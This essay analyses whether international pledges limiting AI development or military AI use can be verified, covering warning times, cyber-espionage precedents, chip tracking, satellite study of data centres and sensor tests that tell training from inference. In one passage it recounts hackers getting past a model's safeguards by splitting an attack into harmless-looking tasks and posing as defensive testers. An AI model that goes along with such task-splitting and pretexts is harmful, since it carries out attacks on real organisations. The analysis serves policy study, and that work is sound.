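The objection is right about intentions. If only 150 of the 300 dishonest states started a forbidden project this year, the services would miss 60 of those. Nearly all of the 150 that waited would also cause no alarm, because they would be doing nothing wrong yet. After a year without an alarm at 60% detection, the chance that the state is dishonest would be about 23%, instead of 15%.

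However, the chance that the state has begun to build the forbidden system would be only about 7%, down from 15% at the start of the year. For the next few months, this second number matters more to the rival, because a dishonest state without the system cannot yet do the harm. Under a use pledge, by contrast, a dishonest state can have the finished system ready while it waits, and can keep improving it.

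An aggressive state therefore loses far more by waiting under a development pledge than under a use pledge, provided the development pledge covers the capability it wants. If it could get the same capability with a smaller training run or by stealing weights, it could wait comfortably under a development pledge too.

### From the decision to the harm

A rival gets a warning only if it becomes confident that a state is cheating before that state can do harm. The cheating state first decides to cheat, and its preparations then leave a first trace, which is evidence that a rival could collect. Detection comes when the rival collects this evidence and notices that something may be wrong. The rival reaches a confident judgement later, when its leaders are sure enough to act. Meanwhile, the cheating state is working towards a usable capability, after which it can do harm. Warning time runs from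 the confident judgement to the moment when harm becomes possible.

A rival may detect a violation long before it can be confident that one occurred. In the example with 60% detection, a single alarm left the rival 84% sure. A second alarm of the same quality, from an independent source, would make the rival about 98% sure, but might take weeks to arrive. Leaders who act on the first alarm gain time but run a greater risk of confronting an innocent state.

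Governments have thought about this sequence for decades for nuclear weapons. The IAEA estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of nuclear material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. Its 2022 glossary gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for compounds such as their oxides, one to three months for material still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state already has the necessary plants, has practised with dummy parts, and has finished and tested the rest of the bomb. A rival judging how much warning an AI pledge gives should likewise assume that the state has already done all the preparation its pledge allows.

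The IAEA's inspectors officially aim for "timely detection", but Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued that detection can meet its target and still not give timely warning, meaning notice early enough to stop the bomb. The target was to discover the diversion of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month. A state that already had the metal could make the bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Cochran thought that estimate reasonable, since by his reckoning American scientists made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even detection within those 7 to 10 days would not leave enough time for the agency's staff to write a report and its board to take the matter to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work.

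In the fastest route, called "breakout", a state takes over a plant that inspectors have been monitoring and reconfigures it to make uranium for weapons. Inspectors may notice this immediately, so the danger is the speed. Cochran cites the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that centrifuge plants reach full production within hours of such a change, while older gaseous diffusion plants take months. The same breach therefore gives much less warning at a centrifuge plant.

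A state can also start closer to its goal. By Cochran's figures, starting with fresh reactor fuel instead of natural uranium cuts the enrichment work by more than 80%, if the state is willing to waste some of the fuel. A finished general-purpose AI model offers a similar head start, and probably a larger one, because fine-tuning takes so little compute.

Three invented timelines show how much the starting point matters. In each, day 0 is the day the government decides to cheat. In the first, the government uses a system it has already installed. In the second, it secretly trains a new model. In the third, it turns a model it already has into a forbidden cyber weapon.

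| Event | Using an installed system | Training a new model | Adapting an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trace | Day 1 | Day 20 | Day 2 |
| Detection | Day 1 | Day 45 | Day 20 |
| Confident judgement | Day 31 | Day 90 | Day 50 |
| Usable capability | Before day 0 | Day 180 | Day 5 |
| Earliest harm | Day 1 | Day 180 | Day 5 |
| Warning time | −30 days | 90 days | −45 days |

The state that uses an installed system strikes on day 1. The victim notices the damage immediately but takes 30 days to establish who was responsible. It may still be able to retaliate or repair its defences before a second strike, but it had no warning of the first.

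A state that adapts a model it already has is ready by day 5, so even a rival that saw the first trace on day 2 and was immediately sure what it meant would have only three days to respond. If the state adapts the model and then waits until day 100 to attack, the rival will know on day 50 that something is wrong. But by then the state can attack at any time, so the rival has to respond under threat.

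Cochran saw the same difficulty with nuclear material and argued that states without nuclear weapons should not be permitted to hold the material at all, or to run enrichment plants, where timely warning is impossible. The equivalent for AI would be a promise not to hold a general model that a state could quickly adapt. A state without such a model would give up fairly little by making this promise. The United States and China would have to give up models they already have, so a promise that gives months of warning is easier for them to make about models they have yet to train.

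The new training run is the only case in the table in which the rival gets any warning, and the 90 days of warning are not guaranteed. The rival has a 60% chance of noticing the project, so it has a 40% chance of getting no warning. A state in a hurry can also shorten the warning by using more chips. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10^27 operations takes 180 days on about 160,000 chips. On 320,000 chips it would finish on day 90, the day the rival became sure, unless the project's larger size made the rival sure sooner.

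A state can also shorten the timeline during years of compliance, because a pledge that forbids only large training runs lets it keep improving its training software. If better software let it train the same model in 100 days, and the rival still needed 90 days to be sure, the rival would have only 10 days of warning. Whether 10 days, or even 90, would be enough depends on what the rival can do in that time.

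## What a forbidden use leaves behind

The case for limiting AI development assumes that, until cheating becomes advantageous, a state that intends to keep a use pledge looks the same as one that does not. How true this is depends on which use is forbidden. A gas attack or a torpedoed ship at least shows the victim what kind of weapon the attacker used. An AI system acts through other things, such as computer networks, missiles or staff officers, and the victim may see only those.

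| Forbidden use | What a rival sees | When | What stays in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a power grid | A blackout | At once | Who ordered it, and whether AI took part |
| Running an influence campaign | Posts from many accounts | After weeks or months, if at all | Who wrote them, and whether a person did |
| Choosing targets for bombing | The strikes | At once | Whether an analyst or a model chose them |
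| Designing a weapon | The weapon | At its first test or use, perhaps years later | Whether AI helped |
| Leaving a decision to a machine | The result of the decision, if there is one | Perhaps never | Who or what decided |

A bomb crater looks the same whether an analyst or a model picked the building. The pace of the bombing may be a hint, since an army that used to find a few good targets a day and now finds hundreds has probably automated some of the work. But the pace alone doesn't show whether officers still check each target. Weapon design gives a rival even less evidence, because a finished missile carries no sign of whether a person or a model did the calculations.

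### Finding the author of an attack

After a cyberattack, the victim's main problem is attribution, or working out who was responsible. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) describes how the company's investigators did this. They never had a single decisive clue, so they collected small ones over time. They considered who could afford an operation of that size, whether the intruders used common or unusual tools, and which files they wanted. They also looked for slips, such as the language settings in a malicious program or the hours the intruders worked. An attacker can plant false clues, but in FireEye's experience human error often exposes the deception.

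Several of these clues come from human habits. An AI agent may leave fewer of them, because it can work at any hour and write new tools for each victim. To show that a pledge about AI was broken, the victim must also prove that an AI carried out the attack, because an attack by human hackers would not break the pledge.

Outsiders can sometimes tell that AI was used. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations. The company found out because the hackers had accounts on its service. If they had run a model on their own chips, no outside company would have had records of what they asked it to do.

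### The promise not to steal trade secrets

Nobody has measured compliance with a pledge on AI use, but security companies have measured compliance with a similar pledge on hacking. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their government would not hack companies to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for economic advantage, or knowingly support anyone who did. FireEye then reviewed its records back to early 2013 and found 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. American organisations were the targets in 182 of the break-ins.

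The monthly counts below are of break-ins still active that month, so a long one is counted in several months. The first and last figures come from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the July figure from Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, and the autumn figure from an analysis on the legal site Lawfare.

| Month | Active break-ins | Timing |
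|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 | 17 months before the pledge |
| July 2015 | 40 | Two months before the pledge |
| From autumn 2015 | Fewer than 10 a month | Just after the pledge |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Eight months after the pledge |

In June 2016, American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). But the pledge cannot explain all of the decline in espionage, because nearly half of it had happened by July 2015, before the pledge. FireEye pointed to other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. In 2013 Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, had publicly traced years of corporate theft to the Chinese army's Unit 61398. The United States charged five officers with economic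 espionage in May 2014 and prepared sanctions in 2015.

The steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, as the two governments were approaching their agreement, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. FireEye suspected that China might have arranged the drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. It is also possible that Chinese officials had already decided to make the promise and were starting to keep it, and the counts fit either explanation. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* presents FireEye's investigation in a way more favourable to the pledge, describing the decline as "coinciding with the Xi Agreement".

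The figures also cover only what FireEye could see, which depended on who its customers were. One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them, and some of the new ones included techniques to avoid detection. The count can therefore fall because groups hide better as well as because they stop.

Even when FireEye saw a break-in, it was hard to tell whether it violated the pledge. Between the pledge and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. At one American technology company, intruders had gathered data on navigational software into compressed files, probably to steal it. Such software could be used in a missile or a commercial product, and the pledge forbade only theft for economic advantage. FireEye said it was difficult to classify such cases without seeing how the thieves used the data. It was also often hard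 to tell whether the government had directed the intruders, since the 72 groups ranged from military units to contractors, "patriotic hackers" and criminals.

American officials eventually accused China of breaking its 2015 commitment. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month, the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said the men had stolen from more than 45 technology companies and had broken into firms that run other companies' networks. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said this violated the commitment, but China denied the accusation.

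The charges came more than three years after the pledge, though the government may have been sure of its case well before it announced them. Some of the alleged break-ins happened while FireEye's count was falling. An intruder who gets into one network-management firm can reach many of its clients, so a few break-ins can lead to a large amount of theft.

Slow discovery is tolerable for a pledge on commercial spying because each theft does limited damage and the victim can impose sanctions afterwards. The promise also seems to have had some value for a while, though the indictments and threatened sanctions probably accounted for much of the effect. A pledge not to black out a country would lack these advantages. There would be no monthly count of small breaches to watch, and the first breach might be the only one that mattered.

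### When nobody outside can see who decides

Of the pledges on AI use, promises to keep humans in control of weapons are the hardest to check, because a breach may change nothing outside the command post. Governments have worded these promises in several ways, and each wording forbids something different.

In February 2023 the US State Department issued a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Depp (2023) pointed out in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* that the United States was at first the only signatory, although the aim was an international consensus. Most of the declaration concerned good practice, such as legal reviews, testing and auditable systems. One clause called for human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, which closely matched existing American policy. Dozens of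 states endorsed a revised version later that year, but it left out the nuclear clause.

Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders saw a need to "maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. Asia Financial reported that China's official summary made the same point, so both governments had put it in writing. The American readout also mentioned developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague to forbid any particular act.

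The understanding after the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 is broader and less certain. Bessent described it on television the next day, as AsiaOne reported. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

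| Wording | An act that would break it | An act that would not |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: human control of actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Sending the president an AI system's warning of attack that no officer has checked | Using AI to sort satellite images for officers to check |
| 2024: human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Letting a system launch by itself when it detects an attack | Letting AI recommend a launch |
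| 2026, broad version: humans in any military decision | Letting an AI air-defence gun choose and fire at a drone | Having an officer approve each target after a glance |
| 2026, narrow version: a human in the launch of any major operation | Letting AI start a bombing campaign | Letting AI run the campaign once an officer has started it |

A rival cannot tell which of the 2026 versions China thinks it accepted, or whether it accepted either. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains Xi's familiar call to keep AI under human control, but nothing about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the talks, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. If the United States accused China of a breach, China could reply that it had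 never made the promise.

Earlier in 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a written set of 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but the United States and China did not, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did.

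Suppose both countries had signed the most clearly worded of these pledges, the one on nuclear use. A state could breach it by installing software that launches missiles when sensors indicate an attack. Only the engineers, some officers and a few political leaders would need to know. The software might remain in the command system for years without launching anything. If it did launch missiles, radar would show the rival where they came from but not whether a president had ordered the launch.

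The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which went into service in 1985, could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if it sensed nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Western readers first learned of it from public sources in 1993. Perimeter left the last step to people, so it might not have breached the 2024 statement, but a fully automatic version could have looked the same from abroad.

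The example also shows that a use pledge can fail for reasons other than speed. A state breaks a promise to *maintain* human control on the day it hands control to a machine, perhaps years before any harm. In principle the rival could have years of warning, but it would need a spy or a defector to learn of the breach.

Even full knowledge of a military's procedures might not settle whether it had broken a promise. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account and said analysts examined targets independently. If the officer was right, a human was involved in every decision, and the broad version of the Shenzhen understanding would allow the practice,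 though many people would still say the machine was choosing the targets.

States may nevertheless keep the nuclear pledge. Depp observed that no country had said it wanted AI to control nuclear launches, and leaders have an obvious reason to want that power for themselves. A rival can reasonably find this reassuring, but it had the same reason for reassurance before the pledge.

### Could inspectors find the human?

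In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) explains why inspection is difficult. AI programs leave no visible mark when they run, military software is long and often impossible for people to decipher, and states want to keep it secret. An inspector who saw only part of a drone's software could not rule out that an AI program in the rest secretly controlled its weapons.

He proposes that inspectors examine only the subsystem that fires the weapon, while the state keeps the rest closed. Inspectors assume that every closed part contains AI and trace where the firing subsystem gets its commands. They treat the weapon as one that AI could fire if a command can come from a closed part, and pass it if commands can come only from a console where a person sits.

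Before leaving, the inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the software, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. On a later visit they would compute the hash again and compare the two. A sensor attached to the weapon might also pick up the faint radiation that electronics emit, which would change if the weapon ran different software. Mittelsteadt presents these as possibilities that engineers still have to test.

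For a drone, this could give inspectors some chance of catching a breach that would otherwise be invisible. It would not show whether the person at the console thinks for ten minutes or presses the button whenever the AI advises it. It also requires access, which a state that makes a pledge on its own has not offered. States would probably be least willing to give access to their nuclear command systems, because a rival that learned how launch orders travel could plan to block them.

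Washington and Beijing could raise a suspected breach through their new channel for AI incidents. But without inspectors, the accusing government would receive only the suspected government's own account.

### Preparation that a rival can see

Preparations for a forbidden use of AI can be visible. A military that plans to rely on AI has to write doctrine, buy equipment, create units and train people, and it does some of this in public.

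China did much of the build-up of its hacking forces in public. FireEye's timeline includes a 2013 military text describing specialised network warfare forces and a 2015 strategy paper promising to develop a cyber force faster. On the last day of 2015, Xi's reorganisation put cyber operations on the same level as the other branches of the military. Contracts can be just as informative. In 2021, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, used nearly 350 Chinese military contracts to study what AI equipment the armed forces were buying.

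Exercises may show both that a system exists and how it works. If a drone swarm loses its radio link and still attacks new targets within seconds, no person chose them. A rival with good sensors could observe this, and the drones' owner might have trouble denying it.

Most preparation is much more ambiguous. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a state will break its promise never to attack power grids with AI. It then learns that the state has set up a military unit for AI cyber operations. If 95% of dishonest states would have such a unit, but so would 80% of honest ones, the discovery raises the estimate only to about 34%. Honest states want the unit for defence, spying and operations the pledge allows. China's cyber reorganisation was also hard to interpret. It looked like preparation for more hacking, yet FireEye thought the wider military reforms helped explain why commercial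 break-ins fell.

A stronger sign is preparation that has few innocent explanations. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had gained footholds in the networks of American energy, water and transport companies. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, because the targets were of little use for ordinary spying. China denied involvement. The victims had evidence of preparation before any blackout, which we would not expect from the premise. But the hackers had been inside some of the networks for at least five years. If they could have caused a blackout at any time in that period, the victims were mostly lucky to get a warning first.

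Keeping a pledge can also leave evidence. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general, objected that the 2023 declaration would limit American commanders in ways the law did not require. Depp replied that developers have to work on matters such as unintended bias from the beginning, so it helps if a government announces its standards before it builds the weapons. A government that follows such standards will have legal reviews, test results and training manuals, and could show some of them to a rival. A dishonest government could produce the same documents, but it would have to train its forces in one procedure and secretly prepare them for another. More people would then know about the deception, and any of them could leak it.

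### What the computers can show

Some uses of AI need so much inference that the computers running them can be detected. For example, suppose 100,000 copies of a trillion-weight model each write 50 tokens a second while searching for weaknesses in a rival's networks. At two operations per weight per token, they need 10^19 operations a second. That takes 25,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, and probably more in practice because chips tend to be less efficient at inference than at training. An intelligence service could find a data centre of that size from its power supply and cooling.

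A single copy of the model that advises on nuclear launches needs at most a few dozen chips, mainly to hold its two terabytes of weights in memory. The chips would fit in a bunker with the rest of the equipment. The use that rivals fear most may therefore be one of those that need the least computing power.

An outside observer who finds the data centre learns little about what the models are being used for. Its power use can show that the chips are busy, but a bank checking its own software could keep them as busy as a military looking for ways into another country's software. Even with monitoring at a declared data centre, the amount of inference alone would not distinguish these uses.

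Reading the models' instructions would reveal more, if the state allowed it, but a defender and an attacker could both ask a model to find flaws in the software that controls electrical substations, particularly when both countries buy that software from the same manufacturer. The operators can also divide an attack into small tasks that look harmless separately, with one copy of the model studying a program, another writing code to exploit a flaw, and a third testing the code on a simulated network. In the campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the hackers divided the work this way and told the model that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests.

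The target may never appear in the data centre, because ordinary software elsewhere can hold the list of addresses and insert them only when the attack begins. An inspector who had read every instruction up to that point would have seen a large programme of security research, and that description might have been accurate.

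## What forbidden training and construction leave behind

A state that secretly trains a large AI model can leave traces at every stage, from buying the chips to running them. The case for limits on AI development depends on rivals being able to see and understand some of these traces. The table follows a hypothetical project, a forbidden training run of 10^27 operations on 100,000 chips in a new data centre. At the speeds assumed earlier, building the data centre takes at least four months and training the model takes more than nine.

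| Trace | Who could collect it | Time left before the model is ready | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or diverting chips | Chipmakers, customs officers, exporting governments | More than a year | Companies buy the same chips for chatbots, or stockpile them |
| Clearing a site and building on it | Anyone who buys satellite images | About a year | An ordinary commercial data centre |
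| Power lines and cooling | Satellite analysts, grid companies, equipment suppliers | Nine months to a year | A commercial data centre, or another heavy industry |
| Moving staff | Colleagues, journalists, spies | Varies | A new company that guards its trade secrets |
| Running the chips | Grid companies, insiders, inspectors | Nine months or less | Inference, or training within the limit |

### Buying the chips

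Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a state that acquires 100,000 of them usually leaves records with a supplier. Scher and Thiergart would therefore have inspectors track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres. These may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

Suppliers' records help only if someone checks who the customer really is. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, evaded American export restrictions. It used a Chinese proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. RAND estimates that their combined computing power is roughly that of a million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations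 a second, the speed assumed throughout these examples, so a million could finish the forbidden run in a month.

TSMC had records of the orders but, in RAND's view, failed to do basic checks. The diversion came to light in October 2024, after the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor and found a TSMC die inside. By then Huawei had a large supply. Even the highest estimates of chip smuggling had typically involved tens of thousands of chips, so anyone relying on them would have badly underestimated what Huawei could build.

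A state that makes its own chips leaves no customs records, so rivals have to estimate what its factories produce. A large purchase is the earliest trace, but also one of the most ambiguous, because rivals have to guess why the buyer wants the chips. Chinese companies, for example, have good commercial reasons to stockpile chips whenever they expect tighter export controls.

### Land, power and cooling

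Construction is much harder to hide, because analysts can buy satellite images of almost any place on Earth and compare them month by month. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted more than 1,000 data centres in China belonging to over 60 operators. They put total capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts for the United States by the end of 2026. Earlier published estimates for China had differed by a factor of 15, even though nobody was trying to hide most of these buildings.

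According to the same study, one more building attracts little attention because China routinely completes a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year. Developers have announced 20 gigawatts of projects with dates and about 30 gigawatts more without them. A state could also avoid clearing land by installing its chips in an existing data centre, since many have empty space. It would probably have to add power and cooling, because AI servers use far more electricity in the same space than ordinary ones.

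If each chip, with its share of the server, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need around 140 megawatts. That requires a substation and heavy power lines, and the grid company will know who ordered them. In China the state owns the grid companies, so a foreign government could not simply ask them for the customer's name. New power lines are also common there, since the grid companies plan to spend more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030. A large aluminium smelter can use several times as much power as the forbidden data centre, so a state could try to hide the data centre's power use by building it beside a smelter.

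Cooling reveals more, because computers turn practically all their electricity into heat, and most data centres get rid of it through towers and chillers that a satellite can photograph. A builder could avoid this by piping the heat into a river or the sea, as many power stations do, but would need a site on the water and large pipes.

### The people who know

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A similar sign today would be well-known AI researchers leaving their jobs, no longer publishing and moving to the same remote town. This clue would be weaker than Flerov's, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

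People can also reveal details that images don't show. In September 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek was building a data centre in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the project said it would hold at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Outsiders therefore learned the type and planned number of chips before the data centre was finished. A secret state project would probably leak less, because it would choose its staff more carefully and threaten them with prison. But its managers would have to keep electricians and chip suppliers, as well as researchers, quiet for more than a year.

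### Huawei's data centres at Horinger

A study of another site in Inner Mongolia shows how much outsiders can work out without access. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) combines commercial satellite images with public documents and estimates of chip sales. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, published the study.

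The Horinger campus has three zones, which builders cleared by demolishing villages. The buildings are nearly identical across the zones except for their roofs. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour had no visible cooling. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye judged from this limited cooling that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They excluded it, which left two buildings in the West zone and two in the South.

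They then identified the type, size and number of cooling units on those four buildings and estimated how much heat the units could remove. The computers cannot safely produce more heat than that, so the estimate puts a ceiling of 286 megawatts on their power.

The images also contained signs that the buildings were in use. Water vapour seemed to be rising from at least one cooling tower. In another image, several fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, which appear when the blades are spinning because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. One of the four buildings showed no such signs, and a public disclosure implied that it was complete in September 2026 but not yet running.

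Cottier and Bye worked out the number of chips from estimates of Huawei's sales rather than from the images. They assumed that four months pass between sale and installation, and calculated which chips would have been available as each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does roughly 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the whole Horinger site matched about 81,000 H100s. That is roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest for AI.

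Cottier and Bye are 90% confident that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000 H100s. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of its capacity. The range matters a great deal for warning time:

| Computing power, in H100s | Time to perform 10^27 operations |
|---|---|
| 36,000 (low end for Horinger) | 2 years and 2 months |
| 81,000 (best estimate for Horinger) | Almost a year |
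| 141,000 (high end for Horinger) | Less than 7 months |
| About 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | Less than 4 weeks |

A rival could be confident that Horinger exists but still not know whether a forbidden training run there would take seven months or two years. The satellite images also could not rule out a change of chips. Nvidia's newer B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so smuggled B200s in the same buildings could make the site more than twice as powerful.

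Huawei was not hiding anything at Horinger. Its own documents mention "hypernode" servers, designed mainly to train and run large models, which is one reason to think that much of the campus is for AI. Cottier and Bye expect the campus to serve many kinds of users. They could tell that fans were turning above the chips, but not whether the chips were training a model or running one for customers, which is the main thing a rival would need to know to check a pledge on large training runs.

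### Known data centres and hidden ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the computing a state declares follows the rules. They also have to show that the state does no undeclared computing, either on spare chips at a known data centre or at a secret site.

Checking a known data centre and finding a hidden one require different methods. An inspector with enough access to a known data centre can compare its records with what the machines are doing. A hidden one gives inspectors no records to compare, and a search that finds nothing may just have missed it. That makes counting chips attractive, because if inspectors know how many chips a state has obtained and can find them all in declared buildings, none are left for a secret one.

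The count has to be quite accurate. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger had used about 11% of that stock by August. If the sales estimate were 11% too low, the missing chips could fill another Horinger. The dies that Huawei obtained through its proxy would have caused a far larger error.

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep track of chips after the count. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. States could start this at once if they agreed. Alternatively, timing each chip's replies to servers in known places could show roughly where it is. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply shows the chip is nearby. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could send the reply from a different machine.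 Existing chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this.

Chips abroad complicate the count further. Everlyn and colleagues expect the overseas data centres that big Chinese technology companies lease to approach 4 gigawatts by 2029, and those companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud providers. A forbidden training run on an American company's machines would be a bad risk for China, because the company could notice. A run in a third country might be safer, depending on which country the data centre's owner sided with.

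### Several checks at once

Any single check can fail, so Baker and colleagues propose six, which they call layers. Each could provide evidence even if a state had defeated the others.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs what it runs, for confidential analysis | Technical problems unsolved, and states may have to replace insecure chips |
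| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and inspectors repeat some of the declared work to see if the totals agree | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report a violation safely and have a reason to do so | Ready, but depends on the number and loyalty of the people in the plot |
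| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, but staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Available without the other state's consent, with uncertain results |

The layers that involve people could be useful with fairly little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They treat satellite images only as a supplement because they consider the images less robust than any of the six layers. All six are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so smaller projects fall outside the scheme.

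Scher and Thiergart are similarly cautious. They think states could verify many agreements even at short notice, but mainly because physical access can replace missing technology. Most of the technical methods they examined need years of development first, though they think one version of a secure device attached to existing chips could be designed and tested in less than two years. Another fairly promising idea is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but an outside link that is just fast enough to send text to users, and too slow for the constant exchange of data that training across many groups requires.

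Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules about what data centres compute if they introduced them today, but could after five years of serious effort. One version would need checking devices in data centres and a shared data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years, which supports the view that limits on building are easier to check than limits on use. They made the estimates deliberately pessimistic by assuming that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss.

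All three reports reach much the same conclusion, but they are not fully independent. Aaron Scher helped write the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage worked on that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. Later work gives little reason to think the estimates were too pessimistic. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues still found that the available methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing. Their group includes Chinese scholars, so interest in the problem extends beyond the West.

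Human inspectors may be more effective than the state of the technology suggests. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the equipment could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. This seems plausible for a run that uses 100,000 chips for nine months, if it takes place in a building the inspectors are allowed to enter.

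### Telling training from inference

An inspector inside a data centre still needs to know what the chips are doing. Training and inference put different loads on them. During training, thousands of chips calculate in step and regularly pause to exchange results. During inference, the work rises and falls as requests arrive. These patterns affect how much current a chip draws, and a sensor can measure that current without reading any data.

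In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a determined state could probably defeat such a test, although the test might work if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Kimpson (2026) has since reported more encouraging results in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses current without touching the circuit, around the supply to a GPU, the kind of chip most developers use for AI. He recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. He then fitted a detection program only to the permitted work (idling and inference), so that it would flag anything that looked different without needing examples of cheating.

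Kimpson disguised the training in five ways, and the program still flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training. In one test he alternated between hidden training and declared inference. The program caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

At that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could cope if the false alarms came at random, because a real training run would set off thousands of sensors together. But if an unusual burst of customer requests disturbed many chips at once, it might look like training. It would take a test on a working data centre to find out whether false alarms more often come at random or together.

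A more serious weakness is that the program learns what is normal from a recording of declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the program flagged idle chips almost all the time, so an inspector would quickly notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the program could learn to treat training as normal and miss it later. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, because a state that let in only the sensors could cheat while it was being made.

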